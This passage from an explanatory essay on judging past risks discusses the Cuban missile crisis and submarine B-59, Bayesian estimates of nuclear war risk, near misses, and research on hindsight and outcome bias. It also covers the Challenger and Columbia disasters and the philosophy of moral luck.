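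Four men say that Savitsky, the captain, ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared, but none of them was on the tower to hear it. Arkhipov was, and his only known public account, from 1997, differs. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he says that a searchlight blinded Savitsky one to three seconds before the gunfire began, so Savitsky physically could not give any orders. In his account, by the time Savitsky could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov doesn't mention an order to prepare the torpedo or any part he played in preventing its use.

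Arkhipov had a reason to leave these things out, since he considered the 1995 article part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces. The submarine commanders' report, written in December 1962, doesn't mention the incident either. The National Security Archive infers that the commanders meant to keep it secret, which seems likely, but they would also have left it out if nothing much had happened. Radchenko agrees with another historian that the chance of Savitsky starting a nuclear war was "exceedingly small".

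### How an estimate can rise after a good outcome

The peaceful end of the crisis should lower estimates of how dangerous it was, but later discoveries can raise them by much more. Suppose that in 1990 a historian thinks there was a 20% chance of an American invasion. The historian puts the chance that an invasion would have led to nuclear war at 50% if the Soviet troops had tactical nuclear weapons and 10% if they didn't, and thinks there is a 5% chance that they did. For simplicity, ignore every other route to nuclear war. The estimated risk is then

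0.2 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.024, or 2.4%.

Taking the peaceful outcome into account barely changes the estimate. By Bayes' rule, it lowers the probability that the weapons were there from 5% to 4.6%, and the estimated risk still rounds to 2.4%. Learning in 1992 that the weapons were there raises the estimate to 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. If the historian then reads about Moscow's prohibition and reduces the 50% to 30%, the estimate falls to 6%.

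The 10% and 6% figures are better estimates of the danger in 1962 than the 2.4% figure, but it would be unfair to judge what Kennedy's advisers believed by them. As in the blind bend example, the right estimate depends on whose information we use.

| American action | What American leaders knew | What they could have found out | Everything true at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forcing B-59 to surface | A Soviet submarine might fight back | It might have a nuclear torpedo | It had one, and its crew was exhausted and poorly informed |
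| Invading Cuba | About 10,000 Soviet troops to fight | The troops might have tactical nuclear weapons | About 40,000 troops with tactical nuclear weapons, which Moscow had probably forbidden them to use |

The middle column is hard to fill in because nobody can say how much American intelligence could have discovered in two weeks. But the advocates of an invasion could have considered, without any new intelligence, that there might be tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba. Hellman notes that they gave this possibility little thought. They should therefore have thought an invasion riskier than they did.

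The right-hand column includes reassuring facts as well as alarming ones. For example, when Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, hinted at a nuclear strike, Khrushchev was horrified and thought Castro was crazy. It leaves out whether Savitsky would calm down, because that was part of the outcome.

The table would look different from the Soviet side. B-59's officers knew they had a nuclear torpedo, but they got only occasional news, from American radio broadcasts. According to Arkhipov, they learned how close the superpowers had been to war only when they got home. Temperatures on board had reached 50°C, and sailors were fainting. The Americans knew their explosions were signals but did not know that the submarine had a nuclear weapon. Each side therefore lacked a fact that would have made it more cautious.

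### Could the crisis have gone otherwise?

Historians can support a claim that events could have gone differently by tracing the steps that would have led to the other outcome. Engineers do something similar in *probabilistic risk assessment*, which breaks a disaster into a sequence of events and estimates the probability of each one. Hellman illustrates this with the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000, when a tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. Before then, Concorde's tyres had been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of other airliners', and more than 10% of those failures had punctured a fuel tank, so an analyst could have seen that Concorde was dangerous before it crashed.

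Another method is to ask how small a change would have been enough to start a nuclear war, as Arkhipov did in 1997. If the captain had instinctively ordered a dive after the first burst of gunfire, nobody underwater could have checked whether the aircraft was shooting at the submarine or past it. The crew would have believed they were at war. In Arkhipov's account, this might have happened if the searchlight had come on a few seconds later, while in Ketov's, a clear stairway might have been enough.

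These changes are tiny, so on the modal account of risk, which looks at how easily a disaster could have happened, the submarine came very close to diving. Nuclear war was not necessarily as close, because the crew would still have had to fire the torpedo and the United States would have had to respond with nuclear weapons. Considering only changes for the worse can also make history look dangerous. If the American aircraft hadn't opened fire at all, Savitsky would have had less to misread. The size of the necessary change can also vary over time. An invasion would have required only a small change early in the crisis, when Kennedy favoured one, but a larger change once he had decided on the quarantine.

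To get a number, analysts multiply the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Hellman suggests about 25% for the chance that B-59 would use its torpedo, if the reports are correct, because one of the two officers involved wanted to. Suppose that there was then a 50% chance of an American nuclear response, and a 50% chance that this would lead to full-scale nuclear war. The risk from B-59 was

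0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6%.

Replacing Hellman's 25% with 1% would lower the risk to 0.25%. The choice between 1% and 25% depends mainly on how far we trust the story about Savitsky's order, and two officers are too few to give a useful frequency. The other two numbers have even less support, since no country has used a nuclear weapon against another nuclear power. For these later steps, Hellman suggests looking at war games and at how often deterrence failed before nuclear weapons existed. A 1983 American war game called Proud Prophet escalated uncontrollably, with hundreds of millions of simulated deaths. But people may take risks in a game that they would not take in a real crisis.

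The estimated risk also depends on which steps the analyst includes. It will be too high if the analyst overlooks a necessary step, and too low if they overlook a whole route to war. Before 1992, nobody in the West could have included a route involving the tactical weapons in Cuba except by guessing.

### Hellman's figures and the National Academies' verdict

Hellman puts the risk that the crisis would escalate to full-scale nuclear war at more than 10%. He thinks humanity would not have much chance of surviving ten crises like it. At exactly 10% each, the chance of surviving all ten would be 35%, and at 20% it would be 11%. He also thinks the submarine incident alone justifies his figure. If so, and if B-59 had a 25% chance of using its torpedo, the chance that its use would have led to full-scale war must have been more than 40%, unless the other submarines added much to the risk.

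Hellman estimates the yearly risk of nuclear war by ruling out figures that are too high or too low. If the risk were 10% a year, we would have been very unlikely to go so many decades without a nuclear war. If it were 0.1% a year, we would expect to go about 1,000 years without one. But with one crisis like Cuba's every sixty years, that period would include roughly 17 such crises, and Hellman doubts we would survive so many. He chooses 1% a year, which he says could be too high or too low by a factor of three. That estimate covers the period between the Cold War and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which he thinks raised the risk considerably.

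The argument against a yearly risk of 0.1% is weaker than the argument against 10%. If a crisis like Cuba happens once every sixty years and has a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the yearly risk is about 0.17%. To reach 1% from such crises alone, each would need a 60% chance of ending in nuclear war. Hellman's 10% is a minimum and he also worries about lesser incidents, so 1% may still be right, but it doesn't follow from his figures for Cuba.

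The National Academies call this method an intuitive approach that deserves further investigation, not a probabilistic risk assessment, and note that nobody has yet tested it widely. They are also cautious about any single figure for the overall risk of nuclear war, because direct evidence is scarce and the risk, unlike that of an earthquake, depends on people who respond to each other. The committee writes that a figure with such large uncertainties "may have little or no policy relevance". It sees more value in setting out how a war could start and in narrower questions, such as whether the communications that control nuclear forces work as intended. It also warns that learning more can increase uncertainty, for example when an analyst discovers a new way for a system to fail. The discovery of the tactical weapons in Cuba had a similar effect.

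In *Reflections*, Scouras, who served on that committee, takes a similar view of the available methods. Historical case studies, expert judgment, probabilistic risk assessment and the theory of complex systems can each contribute something, but none is enough by itself.

### Do near misses show danger or restraint?

A *near miss* is an event that ended without disaster but that people think came close to it. The political scientist Scott Sagan found many from the Cuban missile crisis in American military archives. Katzenstein retells one from 25 October, when a sentry at an air base near Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, the wrong alarm went off, signalling that nuclear war had begun. Pilots were heading down the runway when an officer drove out to stop them.

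Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. Someone had loaded a test tape simulating such an attack at the same moment that a satellite came over the horizon. Normally the operators would have been told about the satellite in advance, but the station that did this was busy with other work.

Sagan compared two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. *High reliability theory* holds that good design and management can keep accidents extremely rare, while *normal accident theory* holds that some are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Sagan found evidence for both but favoured normal accident theory, because military organisations resisted learning from their mistakes. On this reading, Kennedy was prudent but did not fully control his nuclear forces, so good luck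 helped prevent war. Benoît Pelopidas warns in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that people who overlook luck become overconfident that leaders can manage nuclear crises.

Others can read the same events as evidence of restraint. The officer in Wisconsin stopped the aircraft, and further steps would have been needed to turn a mistaken take-off into a war. The US Navy forced three nuclear-armed submarines to the surface, and none fired. Arkhipov was aboard only one of them, so his presence can't explain why the other two didn't fire. Radchenko sees no evidence that Moscow ever intended a nuclear strike from Cuba. He thinks Kennedy's and Khrushchev's experience of the Second World War, in which Khrushchev lost a son, probably made the crisis less dangerous. Schelling argued that leaders become more careful as they get closer to disaster.

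The disagreement is partly about how often a safe system would produce near misses. Suppose that crises are either all dangerous, with a 20% chance each of ending in nuclear war, or all safe, with a 1% chance. Out of 1,000 dangerous crises, 400 come within one step of nuclear war, of which 200 end in war and 200 are near misses. Out of 1,000 safe crises, only 50 come that close, of which 10 end in war and 40 are near misses. A near miss is then five times as probable if crises are dangerous, so it is evidence of danger even though no war occurred.

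But suppose leaders in the safe world often go to the brink deliberately, to frighten the other side, and then nearly always stop. If 400 of the 1,000 safe crises come within one step of war and 10 of those end in war, the other 390 are near misses. A near miss is then about twice as likely in the safe world as in the dangerous one. So people who agree on every fact about a near miss can still disagree about whether it is evidence of danger.

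It helps to ask what stopped each event and whether the same thing would probably work again. Moscow's prohibition on nuclear use and the officer's authority to stop the aircraft in Wisconsin were deliberate safeguards. It would be fair to call it luck that a signalling officer happened to be blocking a stairway. Arkhipov's presence on B-59 is harder to classify, because the Soviet navy had put a senior officer on board but had only one brigade chief of staff for four submarines.

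Even deliberate safeguards can be less reliable than they look. In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs. Three of the safety mechanisms on one bomb failed, but a low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. The incident seems to support high reliability theory, because the designers had included several safeguards in case some failed. But according to Katzenstein, the same switch failed more than twenty times over the next twenty years.

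### How often crises happen and how often they escalate

A simple model helps to separate the points in dispute. The yearly risk of nuclear war is roughly

*r* × *q*,

where *r* is the average number of serious crises per year, and *q* is the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear war. The formula works well when the result is small, and it ignores wars that begin without a crisis.

Years without a nuclear war are evidence only about the yearly risk, which is how often crises occur multiplied by the chance that each leads to nuclear war. One crisis every sixty years with a 50% chance of war gives a yearly risk of 0.83%, and so does one every six years with a 5% chance. If crises occur at random, both also give a 61% chance of sixty years without a nuclear war, so we can't tell which is right from the absence of nuclear war since 1962 and need evidence about the crises themselves.

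| Evidence | What it bears on |
| --- | --- |
| Decades without a nuclear war | The product, *r* × *q* |
| Files that reveal a previously unknown crisis | Raises *r* |
| A crisis that ended without nuclear war | Lowers *q* |
| Details of how far a crisis went and what stopped it | Can raise or lower *q* |
| Safeguards introduced after 1962, such as the hotline between Washington and Moscow | *q* for later crises, but not for the one in 1962 |

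When historians discover another crisis that ended peacefully, they learn that crises were more frequent, which raises the estimated yearly risk of nuclear war, and that one more crisis did not escalate, which lowers it. To see which effect is larger, suppose someone's prior is equivalent to an imaginary record of one nuclear war in ten crises. After *n* real crises without a nuclear war, the estimate of *q*, the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear war, becomes 1/(10 + *n*). The table assumes that all the crises took place within sixty years.

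| Crises found | Crises per year (*r*) | Chance that each leads to nuclear war (*q*) | Yearly risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.017 | 9.1% | 0.15% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 7.7% | 0.38% |
| 12 | 0.2 | 4.5% | 0.91% |
| 60 | 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |

With this prior, each additional crisis raises the estimated yearly risk, but by less than the one before. With sixty times as many crises, the estimate is only about nine times as high, because so many peaceful endings are good evidence that most crises don't escalate. Newly discovered near misses can therefore be bad news, as people who emphasise danger say, but people who emphasise restraint are right that we also have to count how those crises ended.

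Some crises are more dangerous than others, but the model treats them all as equally dangerous. Hellman lists eleven other Cold War incidents, including a false alarm in 1979 and a NATO exercise in 1983, but thinks none was as risky as the Cuban missile crisis. Adding them to the count gives twelve cases without a nuclear war. If the cases were alike and independent, that would rule out a risk above about 22% per case at the usual 95% level. But eleven milder incidents show little about what would happen in another crisis as severe as Cuba's.

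The number of known crises is also unreliable. B-59's story shows that participants can keep a dangerous incident hidden from the public for decades, so there may be others we haven't heard of. But Radchenko says historians sometimes have an incentive to make the known ones sound more dramatic, partly because warning people about nuclear war seems responsible.

The chance that a crisis escalates may depend on what leaders believe about past crises. Katzenstein thinks fear of an accidental war drove Kennedy and Khrushchev towards a settlement. If later leaders conclude from the peaceful outcome that such crises are easy to control, they may be less afraid and take more risks. An estimate based on 1962 would then understate the danger of the next crisis.

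### What a historian can assert

Radchenko goes too far in writing that "it is impossible to put a number on something that did not happen." The driver at the blind bend did not crash, but the risk was one in twenty, based on the traffic counts. There is nothing like a traffic count for the missile crisis. A historian can still give a number as a degree of belief if the evidence and assumptions behind it are clear, but should expect other well-informed people to give very different ones. Such a number can be reasonable even if the world is deterministic, because it describes what the evidence supports.

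Historians can be confident that an invasion would have been more dangerous than American planners believed, because the planners didn't know about most of the Soviet troops or any of the tactical nuclear weapons. It is less certain that the crisis as a whole was more dangerous than they believed, because they also didn't know about Moscow's apparent ban on using nuclear weapons in Cuba or how strongly Khrushchev opposed a nuclear war.

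The popular claim that Arkhipov saved the world assumes that Savitsky gave the order, that the crew would have fired the torpedo without Arkhipov there, and that a nuclear war would have followed. The evidence for the order is hearsay, and nobody can test the other two assumptions. A historian can say that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo, that its officers came under what could have looked like an attack, and that several of their colleagues later said the captain wanted to use the torpedo.

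The peaceful outcome doesn't show that Kennedy and Khrushchev had the crisis under control. Both may have been determined to avoid a nuclear war, but neither directly controlled what happened on the submarine B-59 or the runway in Wisconsin.

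## Why do good outcomes make past gambles look safe?

People who look back on a gamble that ended well can misjudge it in two ways. *Hindsight bias* is overestimating how predictable a result was after learning it. For example, someone hears that the driver at the blind bend got home and concludes that anyone could have seen the road would be clear. *Outcome bias* is judging the quality of a decision by its result when the result adds no information about what the decider could have known. Someone with this bias might accept that the risk was one in twenty but think better of the decision because nobody died.

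### Readers who already knew the ending

Psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) reports the classic experiments on hindsight. Students at two Israeli universities read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar episode, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group saw only a list of four possible endings. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the endings as what had really happened, a different one for each group, so three groups read a false ending. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the passage.

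The table gives average answers for the Gurkha war, with 20 students in each group.

| Ending | Probability given by readers who knew no ending | Probability given by readers who believed this ending had happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

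Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four episodes and 367 students. In every one, readers who believed an ending had happened gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The ending also changed which facts readers thought mattered. According to the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp setbacks. Readers who thought the British had won rated this fact 5.8 for importance on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among readers who thought the Gurkhas had won.

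Raising an estimate after learning the outcome isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who knows of four similar wars, two of which the Gurkhas won, should raise an estimate of 50% on hearing of another Gurkha victory, just as the stranger at the quarry lowered the estimated risk after a safe trip. Fischhoff accepted this, but two further experiments are harder to explain as learning, because students had to estimate what people would say without knowing the ending, and news of the ending can't change that. In one, 80 students read an ending and had to answer as they would have if they hadn't known it. On average, they still put its probability 9.2 points too high. In the other, 94 students guessed the answers of students elsewhere who hadn't known the ending. Those among the 94 who knew it guessed 8.7 points too high.

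The same effect appears in people's memories of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Up to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their predictions. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not.

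In the first experiment, learning an ending roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average. If the same were true at the bend, the perceived odds of getting through would rise from 19 to 1 to 38 to 1, and the risk of a crash would seem to have been about 1 in 39. The real effect is probably smaller, because Fischhoff found that surprising endings changed people's estimates most, and a safe trip round the bend is unsurprising. Hindsight bias should therefore make a safe trip look only slightly safer than it was, but make a crash look much more predictable.

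Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. They report *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, for which 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending, and found an average *d* of 0.60 among 890 participants. *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) repeated the same experiment with 431 Brazilians, following a plan registered in advance. It found no significant difference, and a *d* of only 0.12 with all the comparisons pooled. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, also lists a failed replication from 2024. The two failures may not be independent, because both studies looked at symptoms of depression and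 describe their results in nearly the same words.

The evidence for hindsight bias doesn't come only from this design, though. According to Roese and Vohs's *Hindsight Bias* (2012), the bias had featured in more than 800 papers by 2012, on subjects ranging from labour disputes to medical diagnosis. So the Brazilian result is a better reason to doubt the size of the effect in short stories about strangers than to doubt that the effect exists.

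Hindsight bias may be a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes earlier work by Groß and colleagues, who asked people to estimate facts about a set of objects. People later remembered their estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, even when they had learned only the facts about *other* objects of the same kind. Their estimates for new objects also improved. If people learn by revising what they know, they may no longer be able to recall their original opinion. This would help explain why, as Fischhoff reports in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), warning people about the bias has no discernible effect.

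Fischhoff called the feeling that things had to turn out as they did "creeping determinism", to distinguish it from philosophical determinism, which people hold consciously. A psychological experiment can't refute the arguments of the sceptic about past risk, but someone who merely feels that the driver was always going to be fine shouldn't count that feeling as support for the sceptic. Only about 2% of Fischhoff's readers who knew an ending went as far as the sceptic does and said it had been certain.

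### The same operation, with and without a death

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) examines whether a result affects people's opinion of a decision even when the probabilities are fixed. In the main case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

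Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated the thinking behind this and 14 other medical decisions, on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. When the patient had made the decision, the averages were 1.00 and 0.75. Across all the matched pairs of cases, students rated the success higher 44% of the time, the failure higher 9% of the time, and the two equally otherwise. When Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count, seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

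A reader might reasonably doubt the 8%. If you think there is a 10% chance that the physician overlooked something that raised this patient's risk to 40%, then by Bayes' rule the man's death should raise that probability to about 36%, and his survival should lower it to about 7%. A small suspicion of an oversight would therefore justify rating the two decisions differently.

In another experiment, Baron and Hershey tried to leave less room for suspicion by having 40 students judge gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, on a scale from −30 to 30. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. Students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated his decision to take the $200 higher if they learned that the gamble would have lost (15.1 on average) than if it would have won (9.3).

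One of their tests used playing cards and 111 students. Each student imagined that a classmate chose a deck on behalf of both of them, and that a red card won them $20 each. One deck was ordinary and the other held an unknown mix of red and black cards. In two of the four versions, the classmate tried the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made more sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had few reds, than after a red one. The classmate who lost the first draw therefore made the better decision by switching. Yet among students who read that the classmate had won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Among those who read that the classmate had lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

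Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people in a preregistered online study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an answer they had given to a matching case.

| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | *d* in the replication | *d* in the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
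| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

The change of design makes the two columns of effect sizes hard to compare, but the effect is clearly there, though its meaning is less clear. Only 44 participants in the replication leaned towards saying that the outcome shouldn't count, whereas nearly all the students whom Baron and Hershey asked had said so. Those 44 still showed a bias, with a *d* of 0.64. Most of the others seem to have thought that a good decision is partly one that works, so they weren't violating a standard they accepted. Measuring ratings can't settle this disagreement about what makes a decision good.

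Neither study included people who rated the decision without hearing a result. So we can't tell how much of the gap comes from generosity about successes, which is the only part that matters for past gambles that ended well, and how much comes from harshness about failures.

### Near misses that count as successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied near misses, cases in which chance helped to prevent a failure. Students, NASA staff and NASA contractors rated the manager of a space project whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

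Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. In one experiment, which they later described with Peter Madsen in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), participants had to decide whether to drive an unmanned vehicle on Mars through a likely sandstorm, which had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but one group also read about near misses in which the vehicle had got through sandstorms. About three-quarters of this group drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

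Participants in the near-miss group still accepted the 40% figure but felt more comfortable with it, although a few safe crossings could have given them a reason to think it was too high. Dillon and Tinsley therefore distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and suggest that near misses reduce the felt risk without necessarily changing the calculated one. If so, asking people for a probability may not reveal that a near miss has made them bolder.

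The effect extends beyond spacecraft to natural disasters. Later research by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, reported in Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, found that both professional risk experts and the public took fewer precautions after a near miss with a flood or possible hurricane.

### Burnt rings and falling foam

NASA had made this mistake with the space shuttle. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and on several flights before 1986, hot gas had burned into them. On one flight, the burn reached a third of the depth at which tests suggested a ring would fail. Officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the rings to burn at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, he argued, the bridge has no safety factor, even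 though it is still standing. Challenger took off on a much colder morning than any earlier flight, and broke up when a joint failed.

Columbia's loss followed a similar pattern. The design rules said that nothing should fall off the external fuel tank and damage the orbiter, but insulating foam kept coming off. The accident board found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Because the shuttles came home, managers gradually came to treat foam damage as a repair job between flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already named this process the "normalization of deviance" in her 1996 book on Challenger. In January 2003 a piece of foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Miller's *Ambiguous Threats* recounts how the heat shield failed on the way home as a result, killing all seven astronauts.

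Each safe landing showed that damage of that size in that place was survivable, but it showed much less about how bad the next damage would be. The burning varied from flight to flight, and nobody had a reliable model of what made it deeper. The managers were treating the largest damage so far as if it were an upper limit.

But hindsight also affects how people see the managers. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Someone who knows that a ring destroyed Challenger can easily pick out the reports of burnt rings from thousands of other engineering problems. Fair criticism of the managers has to rest on the information they had at the time. In Challenger's case that information is enough to criticise them, since they knew about the burning, and the night before the launch, engineers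 at the company that made the boosters argued against launching in the cold.

### When closeness makes a gamble look worse

People don't always find near misses reassuring. Karl Halvor Teigen found in *Luck: The Art of a Near Miss* (1996) that people call someone lucky mainly when something worse almost happened. The event needn't be pleasant; a typical example is a person who walks away from a wrecked car.

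Teigen later argued that people also use closeness as a guide to probability. A pedestrian will probably think a falling roof tile was more dangerous if it lands one metre away than if it lands ten metres away, although the chance of a hit may have been the same when the tile began to slide. *When the Unreal Is More Likely Than the Real* (1998) describes narrow escapes after which people judged that the disaster had been more probable than the escape. This is the opposite of hindsight bias. People who call the overtaking riskier once they hear about the lorry may be reacting in the same way.

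Whether a near miss reassures or frightens people seems to depend on what they notice. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a summary by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, who say that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but take more precautions when they see it as a disaster that *almost* occurred. When a lorry fills the mirror, it is hard to avoid seeing a disaster that almost occurred. Foam damage that engineers find and repair after landing is much easier to see as a disaster that did not occur.

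People's existing beliefs also affect how they judge past gambles. For *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts on world politics about claims that history had nearly gone another way. The experts tended to reject such claims when they threatened a favourite theory. Someone who thinks that nuclear deterrence is reliable, for instance, has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis almost led to war. But experts whose own forecasts had failed readily argued that their predictions had almost come true. Those who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could argue that the coup of August 1991 had nearly saved it. Both tendencies were stronger in experts who preferred simple explanations and firm conclusions.

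This doesn't show which of the claims were true. A theory of deterrence that has worked well elsewhere is some evidence about Cuba, and the 1991 coup may have come close to succeeding. But the same experts used a strict standard for one kind of claim and a loose one for the other. A fair test would be to ask experts how much evidence they would want for "it almost happened" before they learn whose theory it helps.

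Fischhoff suggests that helping people reconstruct their earlier point of view might reduce hindsight bias. One obvious method is to list the ways things could have gone wrong, but this can make bad outcomes seem too likely. In a 2001 study by Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow, experts judged how probable peace and war had been at successive stages of the missile crisis. When the experts considered many separate routes to a violent ending, they gave violence a higher probability, and their figures for peace and violence could add up to more than 1. Each route seemed plausible on its own, and the experts didn't lower their other estimates to compensate.

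### When the outcome is fair evidence

Judging a decision by its outcome makes sense when the judge knows less than the decider did. Baron and Hershey divide information into what only the decider knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. Only the judge knows the outcome, but it can be a clue to what the decider knew. A judge who knows only that a space shuttle blew up can reasonably suspect that somebody decided badly. The outcome is especially useful as a clue when deciders have a reason to lie about what they knew.

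Suppose a manager runs a fleet of vans whose drivers overtake on country roads. Half of the overtakings are careful, with a clear view ahead and a 1 in 1,000 risk of a crash. The other half are blind, with a 1 in 20 risk. Out of 2,000 overtakings, the 1,000 careful ones lead to 1 crash and the 1,000 blind ones lead to 50. The manager hears how one overtaking ended and wants to know whether it was blind.

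| What the manager knows besides the result | Probability it was blind, before hearing the result | After a safe trip | After a crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 49% | 98% |
| Camera footage showing that the driver couldn't see round the bend | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without the footage, the manager is right to think much worse of a driver who crashed, because 50 of the 51 crashes followed blind overtakings. With the footage, the result adds nothing about how the driver decided. A manager who has watched it and still gives the driver a better mark for getting through is showing outcome bias. (Whether the driver who crashed deserves more *blame* is a moral question, and the table doesn't answer it.)

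Even a manager without footage can learn almost nothing about a driver's care from a safe trip, since 950 of the 1,000 blind overtakings also ended safely. So "bad outcomes suggest bad decisions" can be a good rule of thumb even though "good outcomes suggest good decisions" is a poor one. When a gamble usually succeeds, people who trust both rules equally will give far too much credit for success.

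Hershey and Baron returned to the question in 1992 with a comment, *Judgment by outcomes: When is it justified?*, which criticised research that called judging by outcomes a bias without establishing that it was one. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the mistake of arguing that because rain makes the road wet, a wet road means it has rained. A wet road doesn't prove that it has rained, but it can make rain more probable, just as a crash makes blind overtaking more probable. How much more probable depends on how often careful drivers crash, so the manager needs the figures for both groups. Lipshitz argues more convincingly that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first deciding whether it is a bias.

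Baron and Hershey observe that governments rarely set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. By the manager's figures, investigating every crash would uncover 50 of the blind overtakings and miss the 950 that didn't end in a crash.

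## Can a gamble that harmed nobody have been wrong or unfair?

A manager who has watched footage of a driver overtaking at a blind bend learns nothing more about the decision by hearing how the trip ended. Many people would still blame the driver more if somebody had died. Blame may depend on more than the quality of a decision, so this is not necessarily outcome bias.

Suppose the driver at the bend also has a passenger, asleep in the back, who would die in the same crash. The driver overtakes without crashing, and the passenger wakes up at home and never hears about it. The driver seems to have wronged the passenger, but it is hard to say what the passenger lost.

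### Luck and blame

The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem in 1976, in two papers both titled *Moral Luck*. A person has moral luck when we judge them morally for something that depended partly on factors beyond their control. Nagel (1976) describes a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and dies partly because of the brakes, the driver will blame himself for the death, but if no child appears, he will have only a little negligence to blame himself for. He was equally negligent in both cases, and he had no control over whether a child ran into the road.

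Williams's main example is a partly fictional version of the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he will become a great artist. Williams thinks our judgment of the decision will depend on whether he succeeds. Nagel adds political cases, such as the Decembrists, who led a failed revolt against the Russian tsar in 1825. They would have been heroes if they had won, but because they lost, they bore some responsibility for the terrible punishment of the troops who followed them.

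Nagel writes that some acts are "so risky, that no results can make them all right". The Trinity test might have been such an act if ignition of the atmosphere had been at all likely on the evidence of the time.

Judging by results doesn't require anyone to change their mind afterwards. Nagel imagines a parent who has left a baby in a bath with the water running and is now running upstairs. The parent already knows that leaving the baby was awful if it has drowned and merely careless if it hasn't. Both judgments are conditional, like the two probabilities of a crash at the bend, so they don't conflict.

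Nagel suggests that overall culpability is roughly the product of a person's fault and the seriousness of the result. Taken literally, this can't be right, because fault multiplied by zero harm is zero, and a careless parent still deserves some blame when the baby is unharmed. A sum would fit his examples better, with some blame for the carelessness and more if the baby dies.

He doesn't claim to have solved the problem. Most of us believe that people are to blame only for what they control, yet we blame the driver who kills a child more than the driver who doesn't. Adam Smith noticed the same conflict in the eighteenth century. He thought that everyone accepts the principle of ignoring results in the abstract, but that hardly anyone's feelings follow it in a particular case.

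One answer is that results matter because they determine what a person has done. The driver who hits the child has killed somebody, unlike the driver with the clear road. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman defends a modest version of this idea, in which the unlucky driver is to blame for more things, but not to a greater degree.

Others hold that outcomes change only what we find out and how we react. A death is often evidence of carelessness, as it was for the manager of the vans, and it leads to an inquiry that a safe trip does not. But this can't explain why we should blame one driver more in Nagel's example, where we already know that both were equally negligent.

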